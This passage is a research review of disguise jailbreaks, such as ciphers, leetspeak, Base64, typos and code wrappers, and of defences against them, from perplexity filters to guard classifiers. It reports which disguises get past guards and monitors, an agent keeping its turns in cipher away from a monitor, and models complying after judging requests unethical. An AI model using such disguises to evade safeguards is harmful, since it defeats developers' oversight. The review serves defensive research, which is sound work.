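Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' performance. A handful of more elaborate ciphers were hard for every model, and Haiku 4.5 failed on several that Opus 4.5 could handle. In GPQA transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding correlated strongly with success at the task (r = 0.79), so much of Haiku's loss came from failing to understand the question. Nikolić and colleagues' tax excludes questions the model didn't answer, but Zhu and colleagues calculate accuracy over all questions, so a refusal or a garbled reply counts as lost ability.

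The two Opus 4.6 rows give the cleanest comparison in the table, because the model and its safety training are the same and only the amount of thinking differs. On GPQA Diamond, maximum thinking reduced the loss from 17.5% to 5.5%.

On CloningScenarios, it increased the loss from 17.3% to 24.5%. Jailbroken accuracy rose by more than ten points, but plain accuracy rose further, from 75.8% to 97.0%. The published scores are all consistent with a set of only 33 questions, each worth about three points. Excluding CloningScenarios would reduce the average loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking from 7.7% to 3.5%.

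The accuracy a model keeps under a jailbreak matters more to an attacker than the percentage it loses. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored 87.3% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the 83.3% Opus 4.5 scored without a jailbreak. Even if the percentage lost stayed constant, attackers would still be better off with each new model, and for these disguises the loss is shrinking.

This downward trend is compatible with the flat one that Nikolić and colleagues found. None of the 28 jailbreaks needs a language model to rewrite the question, so the set excludes PAIR and similar attacks, which caused the largest losses on the Llama models.

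Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude, but work on other models suggests a similar pattern. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Zhuo, Ning and colleagues inserted invisible characters after every visible one to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. With one invisible character after each letter, the word "the" becomes six tokens, three of them noise. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on GSM8K then fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while the smaller Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each letter, DeepSeek scored 70.6% and Qwen 2.2%. Within each family, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but Llama models of every size performed very poorly on the altered text.

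Larger models also handle ordinary typos better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* started with questions that each model could already answer, then added typos to up to 16 tokens. The larger models lost some accuracy, but less than the smaller ones.

### Do harder tasks suffer more?

On average across the table's six rows, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much reasoning each benchmark needs, which they estimated by comparing the models' accuracy when they answered immediately with their best accuracy when they reasoned first. Reasoning added 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, 17 on CloningScenarios, about 7 each on VCT and ProtocolQA, and 1 on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests factual recall.

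Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lost more on the benchmarks that needed more reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is limited evidence, because 5 of the 120 possible orders of five benchmarks would match at least this well by chance. The three models also took the same five tests, so their results aren't independent. At maximum thinking, the losses in the table give a correlation of only 0.60. Haiku lost 30% to 40% on every benchmark, probably because it often failed to decode the question, in which case the question's difficulty didn't matter.

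One possible explanation is that the disguise takes up some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, and small mistakes then build up. Suppose a disguise lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. The chance of a correct answer then drops from 98% to 94% on a two-step problem. On a twenty-step problem, it drops from 82% to 54%, a relative loss of about a third. Zhu and colleagues suggest a mechanism like this but didn't test it.

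The evidence on typos is mixed. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models and found that typos reduced performance more on tasks that required reasoning. Qwen's accuracy on multilingual word problems fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest rate of typos. In *LANTERN* (2026), typos steadily reduced accuracy on MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, which is much harder. *LANTERN* attributes this to the difficulty of the questions outweighing that of the typos. A simpler explanation is that small models, such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama in that test, do little better than guessing on GPQA, so typos can hardly lower their accuracy.

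Nikolić and colleagues found no link between difficulty and lost accuracy either. Under PAIR, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but even more on the school-level ones. Damage to the wording of a question would affect easy and hard problems alike. In the cases where accuracy does fall more on harder tasks, the disguise leaves the question intact, and the model could have solved a good share of the hard questions without the disguise.

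### Length and strangeness

Zhu and colleagues found that models lost more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens to the question. Added length was the best predictor of the loss, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks. The relationship held among the ciphers (0.59) and among the other jailbreaks (0.72), so it doesn't simply reflect the fact that ciphers are long. It was strongest on GPQA Diamond (0.85) and weakest on CloningScenarios (0.41), where the questions are long to begin with and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens, so most disguises were already very long.

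The researchers found no clear link between how strange the disguised text was and how much ability the model lost. They measured strangeness as perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the next token poorly. Its correlation with the loss of ability was −0.25, and 0.13 after they allowed for length, neither of which is distinguishable from zero with 28 jailbreaks. The longest disguises tend to spell out each letter with a few repeated symbols. The tokens in such text soon become predictable, but the model still has to work through all of them to recover the question.

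Longer disguises may also be harder in other ways, so a correlation can't show that length itself lowers accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues tested length more directly by putting irrelevant background in front of the word problems and then inserting the invisible characters. With the background alone, Qwen3-30B, answering without extended thinking, stayed at about 93% accuracy. With one invisible character after each visible one, its accuracy was 43.4% on the bare problems and fell to 37.0%, 28.9% and 5.2% as the background got longer, even though the method of disguise stayed the same.

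Their results also suggest that strangeness can matter even when length stays the same. Qwen's accuracy was 67.1% when the inserted noise was a single repeated character, but only 2.2% when the noise was drawn from a pool of 256 characters. A regular pattern is evidently much easier to ignore. The Claude tests may have shown no effect of strangeness because the long disguises in those jailbreaks happened to be the predictable ones.

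Bacon's cipher writes each letter as a group of five symbols, using only two kinds of symbol. In Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts in a Caesar cipher and 95% in Morse code, but only 1% in Bacon's cipher, and none of the other four models did better. Maskey and colleagues attribute this to the cipher's rarity in training data and to its length, since it produces nearly eight times as many tokens, but their test can't show how much each contributes.

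### The cost of getting past a guard

Zhu and colleagues mark only six of the 19 ciphers in their list of jailbreaks as disguising the answer as well as the question. With the other 13, a strong model can decode the question and then work in plain English, which avoids the problem Guo and colleagues found. But a guard classifier that reads the answer can also understand it.

The researchers tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that had Anthropic's guard: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The guard blocked nearly every request in most of the disguises, including many disguises that also greatly reduced the model's ability. A few complex ciphers got past it between 52% and 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy on the benchmarks by about a third. An attack that a program had optimised against the guard evaded it at a high rate and reduced the model's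 ability very little.

Even the complex ciphers may be less useful to an attacker than those rates suggest. An exchange counts as getting past the guard whenever the guard doesn't block it, even if the model refused or misread the request and there was nothing harmful to block. The researchers also measured evasion and lost ability on different questions. If the two were independent, a cipher that got past the guard 70% of the time and preserved two thirds of the model's accuracy would give an attacker less than half of what the same model would provide with no guard and no disguise.

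The benchmarks contain only harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. Maskey and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless Caesar-cipher texts exactly, but only 64% of harmful instructions in the same cipher, although the prompt asked only for decoding. For GPT-4o, the figures were 90% and 76%. Much of the gap probably reflects refusals rather than reduced ability, but a harmless test can still overstate what an attacker would receive.

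Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers who argue that a model is safe to release shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable. Their evidence supports this well for simple disguises on strong models. Output quality still affects how serious a particular jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a technique a lower score if only some of its outputs work and only an expert can tell which, because the attacker then has to supply the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

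Longer tasks may be a partial exception. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 work as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. At first it decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, which a monitor would notice, so they told it to stay in the cipher throughout. Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, then lowered its score by an average of 40.0%, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary Opus 4.6 on the question sets. Morse code, which had barely lowered the stronger models' scores on the question sets, lowered the agent's score by 60.7%, but ROT13 lowered it by only 1.7%.

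Having to write in cipher can't explain all of this, because the four jailbreaks without a cipher also caused large losses. The agent also didn't always stay in cipher. Between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns were disguised, depending on the cipher, and a monitor could have read the rest.

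## Defences that read through disguises, 2023–2026

Simple disguises only slightly reduce a strong model's ability, so developers can't rely on garbled answers for protection. The earliest defences were designed to detect strange text or scramble it. Later ones are designed to interpret what the text means, which is harder but covers more kinds of disguise.

### Filters for strange text

The early defences targeted greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack which searches for a string of gibberish that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested several simple defences against these suffixes. It didn't test those defences against leetspeak, typos or code, so what follows about those disguises is an inference from how each defence works.

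A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model finds hard to predict. For a prompt of n tokens, it calculates

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

and blocks anything above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among the AdvBench requests, so that none of the plain requests would trigger it. The filter caught almost every GCG suffix on five small models. It also blocked an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in stretches of ten tokens. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the 9% version would flag almost 90 innocent prompts for each real one. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

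Heavy leetspeak and misspelling would probably trigger such a filter. But so would messages from people who spell badly or mix languages, since Aswal and Jaiswal found harmless misspelt Hindi-English just as hard to predict as the harmful kind. One or two typos in a long prompt hardly change its average predictability. Models that have seen plenty of ordinary code can predict it fairly well, so the filter would let most code prompts through.

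### Rewriting the prompt

Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it. Another defence, retokenisation, keeps the text but splits it into different tokens by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The table shows how often two models complied with harmful requests, with 40% of merges skipped in the retokenised rows.

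| Prompt | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 5–6% | 31% |
| With GCG suffix | 79% | 95–96% |
| With GCG suffix, paraphrased | 5% | 33% |
| With GCG suffix, retokenised | 52% | 52% |
| Plain request, retokenised | 11% | 33% |

With paraphrasing, both models complied with the attack prompts about as often as with plain harmful requests. The defence can't do much better, because the target model still has to refuse the paraphrase. Alpaca 7B complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, and paraphrasing reduced the attack's success on it from 96% to 88%. That small reduction came from ChatGPT, which wrote the paraphrases and sometimes objected to a harmful prompt instead of rewriting it. The defence needs an extra model call for every prompt, and it lowered the models' scores on ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%.

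Paraphrasing should work against leetspeak and typos if the paraphrasing model can read them. It would turn "h0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d" into a plain question about bread before the target model sees it. Al Ghanim and colleagues got a similar benefit when they told GPT-4 to translate romanised Arabic before answering. With code, the paraphrasing model might just write another program that does the same thing. Jain and colleagues also limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, which is too short for many programs.

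Retokenisation is poorly suited to all three families. Leetspeak and typos already break words into unusual pieces, and breaking them further doesn't restore the words. It may even do harm, since plain requests succeeded slightly more often after retokenisation (last row of the table). Jain and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to refuse only normally tokenised text. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) reports a much larger increase on Qwen3 8B, where retokenisation raised the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves fluent prompts, from 40.2% to 74.5%.

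### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that GCG suffixes usually stop working if about 10% of their characters change. Their defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each copy and sends them all to the model. A judge then labels each answer harmful or safe. If more than half are harmful, the defence returns a harmful one, and otherwise it returns a safe one. With more than six copies, it cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

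Let α be the chance that an altered copy gets a safe answer. For an even number of copies N, the defence returns a safe answer with probability

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to N

Voting helps a great deal when the attack fails on most altered copies, but it can be slightly worse than using a single copy when the attack succeeds on most of them. If the attack has an 80% chance of failing on each copy (α = 0.8), a vote over ten copies blocks it 99.4% of the time. If α is 0.4, the vote blocks it 36.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

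Leetspeak isn't fragile in this way. If a few more letters of "h0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d" change, the request is about as readable as before and still disguised. A few wrong characters in a program don't hide its purpose either. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the voting but rewords the prompt instead of altering individual characters. This should work better against disguises because a reworded prompt need not keep the odd spelling.

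Voting could work well against repeated random typos. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, an attacker needed only one successful version out of thousands. If a defence tested ten copies of each prompt and took a majority vote, at least six would have to succeed. If each copy had an independent 10% chance, that would happen about 0.015% of the time. The real protection would be weaker, because an attacker can keep the typos that work best and similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

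Robey and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that a suffix always fails once some fixed number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for the same defence.

SmoothLLM calls the model once for each copy of the prompt, and its random changes to the copies also make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. When heavier changes kept the model from understanding a question, it often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted this reply as a jailbreak.

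### Restoring the spelling

Normalisation converts odd text to a standard form before it reaches a guard or a model. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes rules for turning full-width and circled letters into ordinary ones. These rules don't change a Cyrillic "а", which is a separate letter that looks Latin, so a developer also needs a table of look-alikes. Both steps take very little compute.

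Leetspeak takes more care to decode, because a program must turn "br34d" into "bread" but leave "34 g of yeast" alone. It may need the rest of the sentence to tell whether a "1" is a letter. Fixing typos requires a spelling corrector, like the small model that Pruthi and colleagues put in front of BERT, and any corrector will sometimes damage names, part numbers and slang. A developer can limit the harm by giving the corrected copy to the guard and the original to the model. A bad correction may then cause a wrong flag, but it won't change the question the model answers.

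These methods suit leetspeak and typos because both disguises only alter the characters, so restoring them restores the request. Normalisation is also well suited to countering repeated attempts. If it turned every random misspelling of a request back into the same text, an attacker who sent 500 versions would in effect be sending the plain request 500 times. Going by the results of Hughes and colleagues, that would have lowered the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 56% to about 2.5%.

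Code contains almost nothing for a normaliser to correct. A normaliser could join strings that an attacker has split, but it would have left Chen and colleagues' engineering specifications unchanged. A defence can catch them only by identifying what the finished program is for.

### Decoding before answering

Training on more examples can fail to close gaps in safety training. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) notes that the standard method, which teaches a model to refuse common harmful requests directly, generalises poorly to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues mixed human-written harmful prompts into a fifth of a small model's training, but the model still complied with at least 89% of plain harmful requests and 95% of those with a GCG suffix.

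OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a different method, which the company used for o1 and its other reasoning models. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then placed the relevant safety policy in the model's instructions, collected answers whose reasoning referred to the policy, and removed the policy from the prompts. Training on these examples taught the model the content of the policies and how to apply them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policies scored the answers.

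OpenAI's main example is a request in ROT13, with an instruction to reply in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request letter by letter and found that the user wanted help hiding from the police. It compared the request with the policy, noted that the encoding was probably an attempt to get around the policy, and refused.

Wei and colleagues worried that a model able to read ROT13 would be easier to attack, but they also suspected that decoded words help trigger a refusal. A model that reasons before answering can write those words in its reasoning, even when the user forbids them in the answer.

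In the earlier formula, U(d) × (1 − R(d)), decoding should bring the refusal rate for a disguised request, R(d), close to the rate for a plain one. For the medium disguise, raising R(d) from 0.40 to 0.97 would cut the chance of a harmful answer from 48% to 2.4%. Better reading would then help the defender, because the model could apply its ordinary refusals to every disguise it could decode. Decoding helps less directly against a code wrapper, because the model can already read the code and has to reason about its purpose instead.

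OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks from StrongREJECT better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. The announcement doesn't give a separate rate for encoded requests, so the ROT13 example only shows that the method can work. The extra reasoning also takes time and computing power for every user.

### When reasoning makes things worse

Yang compared models with and without a thinking mode and found that attacks nearly always worked better with it. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3, because users can switch its thinking on and off without changing the model. These are the success rates on AdvBench requests, without thinking and then with it:

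| Attack | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 5.6% / 33.3% | 1.0% / 6.2% | 0.8% / 9.2% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 75.6% / 55.2% | 0.6% / 3.1% | 0.2% / 3.3% |
| AutoDAN | 91.9% / 98.1% | 49.2% / 70.8% | 22.9% / 40.2% |
| Text posing as the model's own output | 10.8% / 13.1% | 0.0% / 2.1% | 0.4% / 2.1% |

Thinking raised the rate in 11 of these 12 comparisons. Yang also tested two DeepSeek models that always think, but compared them with different models that don't. Those gaps could come from differences in safety training, so they are weaker evidence.

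In the successful attacks Yang examined, the models often described the request as illegal or unethical in their reasoning, then answered it anyway for "educational purposes". They had understood what the user wanted, so better decoding can't fix this failure. None of the four attacks used leetspeak, typos or a code wrapper, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI trained o1 to apply the company's policies while reasoning, whereas switching on a thinking mode only gives a model more room to reason, and how it uses that room depends on its training.

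Yang also tried starting the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking whether the request was safe. On Qwen3 8B in thinking mode, this cut AutoDAN's success rate on AdvBench from 40.2% to zero. On the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, it cut GCG's success rate from 90.2% to 11.5% but left AutoDAN's at about 97%.

### Guards that read the whole exchange

A guard classifier can block an answer even if the main model fails to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input guard and an output guard at Anthropic. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A model without safeguards wrote harmful and harmless exchanges about each topic, and the researchers expanded this set by translating the exchanges, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They also trained the input guard to block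 attempts to set up a coded conversation. The output guard scores an answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak of a prototype defence, meaning one that worked on nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product.

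An improved version was far more practical. The researchers tested it on 5,681 attempts to get information about chemical weapons, using kinds of attack kept out of the training data. The larger set these attempts came from included ciphers, translations and rewordings. The researchers had removed any prompt that couldn't get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, so unreadable disguises did not inflate the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of the attempts with the guards and 14% without them. With the guards, the model refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000), with a larger increase for questions about chemistry, and needed 23.7% more computation.

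Larger guards caught more attacks and generalised better to unfamiliar inputs, consistent with Wei and colleagues' argument that safeguards should be as capable as the model they protect. Training on more kinds of transformation generally helped too. But the improved guards came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they protected. Rao and colleagues' theorem about weaker detectors, even if sound, would only rule out catching every jailbreak, and a guard can be very useful without catching them all.

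Cunningham and colleagues compared their exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, with the older design and two systems that use less compute. As in the earlier tests, they paid people to attack each system. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Real traffic refused |
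| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

There is a clear saving in compute, but it is unclear whether robustness improved. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older design, there would still be about a 25% chance of it having two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found across the two systems. The equivalent chance for the last system is about 15%. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards changed between tests.

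The new design doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals since 2025 either. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original. The last system blocked at most 0.050% of harmless requests, since some of its refusals will have been correct.

The last system uses a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the protected model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. When the probe flags an exchange, which happened on about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also checks it, and the system combines the two scores.

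Probes are an appealing defence against disguised requests because they can use whatever information the model has extracted from a request. A probe that reads every layer could catch the signs of harm that Aswal and Jaiswal found in Llama 3's middle layers. Cunningham and colleagues' probe worked best when it read every layer, but they didn't test it separately on leetspeak or typos.

These guards cover only weapons capable of mass harm, so stopping a leetspeak request for help with a scam is left to the model's own training and any other guards. Even within that area, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers and no probe, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a few complex ciphers also got past Anthropic's guard, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

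### Testing the defences separately

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) divides defences into four "checkpoints" to find out which ones fail. These check the request's wording, the request's purpose, the answer's wording and the answer's purpose. The researchers designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. Including the plain versions of the requests, they ran 3,312 tests across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

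A judge graded each response from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The weighted success rate is the average grade divided by 3, so it measures average severity rather than the share of attacks that worked. The ordinary success rate, which counts only full compliance, was 22.6%, while the weighted rate was 52.7%. Most of the gap comes from the roughly 42% of responses that gave most of the requested information. Counting those responses as full successes would raise the ordinary rate to about 64%.

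Techniques aimed at the wording of the request had a weighted rate of 13%, compared with 72% to 79% for those aimed at the answer. The table gives weighted rates for the techniques closest to the three families, with one undisguised technique for comparison.

| Form of the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Leetspeak | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
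| Split across variables | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Prose with a claimed preventive purpose | 69% | 60% | 80% |
| Pseudocode with a claimed defensive purpose | 89% | 54% | 79% |

Leetspeak and splitting a request across variables both did worse than the plain request on all three models, although splitting had worked in 11 of 12 cases on ChatGPT in early 2023. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that such tricks now make models suspicious, and they quote Claude pointing out the attempt before refusing. But on GPT-5, the drop for leetspeak was only two grade points out of a possible 243, which could easily be chance. The test also used one fixed leetspeak version of each request, so it is weak evidence about trying thousands of random ones.

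The pseudocode result may not show a serious weakness to code, because those prompts also claimed a defensive purpose and asked for mild wording in the answer. Ordinary prose with a preventive purpose did about as well on Claude and Gemini. The pseudocode prompts had a clear advantage only on GPT-5, and the code format may not explain it, since the two techniques also differ in other ways.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju name output checks as the main weakness of current models, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Every technique aimed at the answer also disguised the purpose of the request, so it attacked more than one checkpoint. The judge may also have inflated the success rates. It was given the category of harm but not the original request, so it may have counted a sound guide to detecting fraud as harmful because such a guide has to explain something about how fraud works. They also didn't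 run a separate guard on the successful answers, so they couldn't tell how many it would have caught.

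## Two tests of small models in late 2026

Two studies of small open models from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether disguising harmful requests works. In October, Maddula found that leetspeak and Base64 made harmful answers much rarer. Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that obfuscation was the most successful of five kinds of attack. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, so the choice of models probably explains little of the difference. Most of it seems to come from what each study counted as a success.

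### Four outcomes instead of two

Maddula used a language model to write 300 harmful requests, 50 in each of six categories such as cybercrime and harassment. A program then rewrote each request in six disguises. Maddula ran the original and disguised versions once each on the four models above and Gemma 3 4B, which produced 10,500 responses.

Simple rules labelled blank responses and short refusals. A much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave each of the rest one of four labels, based on the original request, the disguised version and the response. "Harmful compliance" meant that the tested model had worked out the harmful meaning and given help that someone could act on. "Safe response" meant that it had understood the request and refused or handled it safely. "Comprehension failure" required positive evidence of misunderstanding, such as an answer to a different question or a statement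 that the text was unreadable. "Indeterminate" covered empty and corrupt responses.

| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Comprehension failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 22.87% | 0.27% |
| Emoji added | 20.27% | 0.13% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.20% | 0.67% |
| Look-alike Cyrillic letters | 16.87% | 6.33% |
| Leetspeak | 2.40% | 36.47% |
| Leetspeak with emoji and look-alikes | 2.40% | 34.47% |
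| Base64 | 0.13% | 65.60% |

Leetspeak cut these models' harmful compliance nearly tenfold, mostly because they misunderstood the requests. In 343 cases, a model had answered a plain request harmfully. When the same models received the same requests in leetspeak, they misunderstood 242, handled 67 safely and still answered 26 harmfully. The other 8 responses were indeterminate.

The models gave only 36 harmful answers to leetspeak, and 10 of those came from the 1,157 cases in which the plain request had failed. An attacker who switched to leetspeak after a failure would therefore have succeeded less than 1% of the time. Some of those 10 requests might also have worked on a second plain try, since each model answered each version only once.

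The leetspeak was unusually heavy. The program replaced every lowercase a, e, i, o, s and t with a digit, so "step-by-step instructions for baking bread" would become "573p-by-573p 1n57ruc710n5 f0r b4k1ng br34d". A person who knows leetspeak can work out "573p" from context, but by itself it looks more like a part number or a video resolution such as 720p. A model that reads it that way misses the request for steps. Maddula calls one kind of failure "hallucinated benignity", where the model gives the text an innocent meaning it doesn't have.

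### One model behind most of the harmful answers

Mistral 7B gave 1,053 of the study's 1,232 harmful answers, or 85.47%. It gave harmful answers to 273 of the 300 plain requests, while the other four models together did so in 70 of 1,200 cases. Mistral AI's *Announcing Mistral 7B* describes the chat version as a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanism, and its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* repeats this for a later release.

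In the table, the leetspeak and Base64 cells give harmful compliance, then comprehension failure.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Leetspeak | Base64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 8.3% / 84.3% | 0.0% / 96.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 2.3% / 3.0% | 0.7% / 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 1.0% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0.0% / 42.0% | 0.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 27.0% |

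Mistral therefore accounts for most of the pooled fall in harmful compliance from 22.87% to 2.40%. It refused so few requests that the disguise mostly made them harder for it to read. Without Mistral, harmful compliance falls from 5.8% to 0.9%.

Gemma 2 is the most interesting of the other models because it could read the leetspeak, misunderstanding only 9 of the 300 requests. Yet its harmful answers fell from 36 to 7. Leetspeak seems to have made it more cautious, an effect Dhahbi and Thimmaraju suspected in much larger models.

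The emoji and invisible-character disguises reduced Gemma 2's harmful answers further, to below 1%, with no misunderstandings. This drop can't be credited to the characters themselves, because both disguises also put the request inside a "How to" question, which may have been enough to prompt a refusal. The look-alike version had an emoji but no such question, and Gemma 2's rate stayed at 10.3%.

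### What the labels may have missed

One person labelled 150 of Maddula's responses without seeing the automatic labels. On a random 100, the person's labels matched the automatic ones 93 times. Agreement was lower for comprehension failures, the label that matters most here. Of 29 responses given that label in leetspeak, Base64 and the mixed disguise, the annotator confirmed 19 and called 6 safe, 2 harmful and 2 indeterminate. If 2 in 29 of all the leetspeak failures were harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers in leetspeak would double to about 5%. Two cases are far too few for a reliable correction, but even the doubled rate is well below the rate for plain prompts.

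The opposite error is also possible, because a short refusal counted as safe whether or not the model had read the request. Many of Llama 3.1 8B's "safe" responses to Base64 requests in Maddula's test may have been refusals of a string that it couldn't decode. Its failure rate of only 27% makes it appear to have understood most of the requests, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that neither it nor the other three models they tested could read Base64.

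Unlike Maddula, Zhang and colleagues also disguised harmless requests. When requests were written in look-alike letters inside a prompt that announced an encoding, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. The announcement caused most of the refusals of harmless requests. With ordinary letters, the model refused 83% of them when the prompt included the announcement and 10% when it didn't. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests in look-alike letters but only 30% of the harmless ones, so it could still tell them apart fairly well. A test with only harmful requests would have made Llama look slightly safer than Qwen.

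The wording around a disguise can reverse a result. In Maddula's test, Mistral answered 58.7% of the look-alike requests harmfully. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral refused 91% of them but only 38% of the plain requests. The two sets of requests differed, but the announcement probably mattered too, since adding it to plain text raised Mistral's refusals from 37% to 60% in a separate run.

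Maddula infers from a model's response whether it understood the request, whereas Bin Safi tests comprehension directly, without asking the model to answer the request. Maddula's label would cover both models that cannot read the text at all and small models that fail as Bin Safi found, recovering a meaning without using it.

The test setup may have caused some of the failures. At least four of the five models ran in compressed 4-bit versions, which may process odd text less well than the originals. Maddula also asked the two Gemma models and Mistral to keep their answers to 75 words but gave the Llama models no limit, so comparisons between those groups are less reliable than comparisons within one model.

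A sixth model, gpt-oss 20B, returned blank responses to all 300 Base64 requests. Scoring responses only as harmful or not would have made it look perfectly safe, but Maddula traced the blanks to the generation settings and left the model out of the main analysis. The model did respond to the leetspeak requests, misunderstanding only 4% of them and answering 1.7% harmfully.

### What 62.3% means

Niloy and Rahaman tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct requests, role play, hypothetical scenarios, commands to override the model's instructions, and obfuscation. The obfuscated prompts included leetspeak, Base64, ROT13, pig Latin, separated letters and other languages, so their combined success rate doesn't measure leetspeak alone.

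In the November version of the study, a language model judged the content of each response, and both "partial" and "harmful" responses counted as successes. Obfuscation succeeded 62.3% of the time, the highest rate of the five families, but only 7.1% of responses to obfuscated prompts were harmful, while 55.2% were partial. With 50 prompts sent to each of seven models, that is about 25 harmful responses and 193 partial ones.

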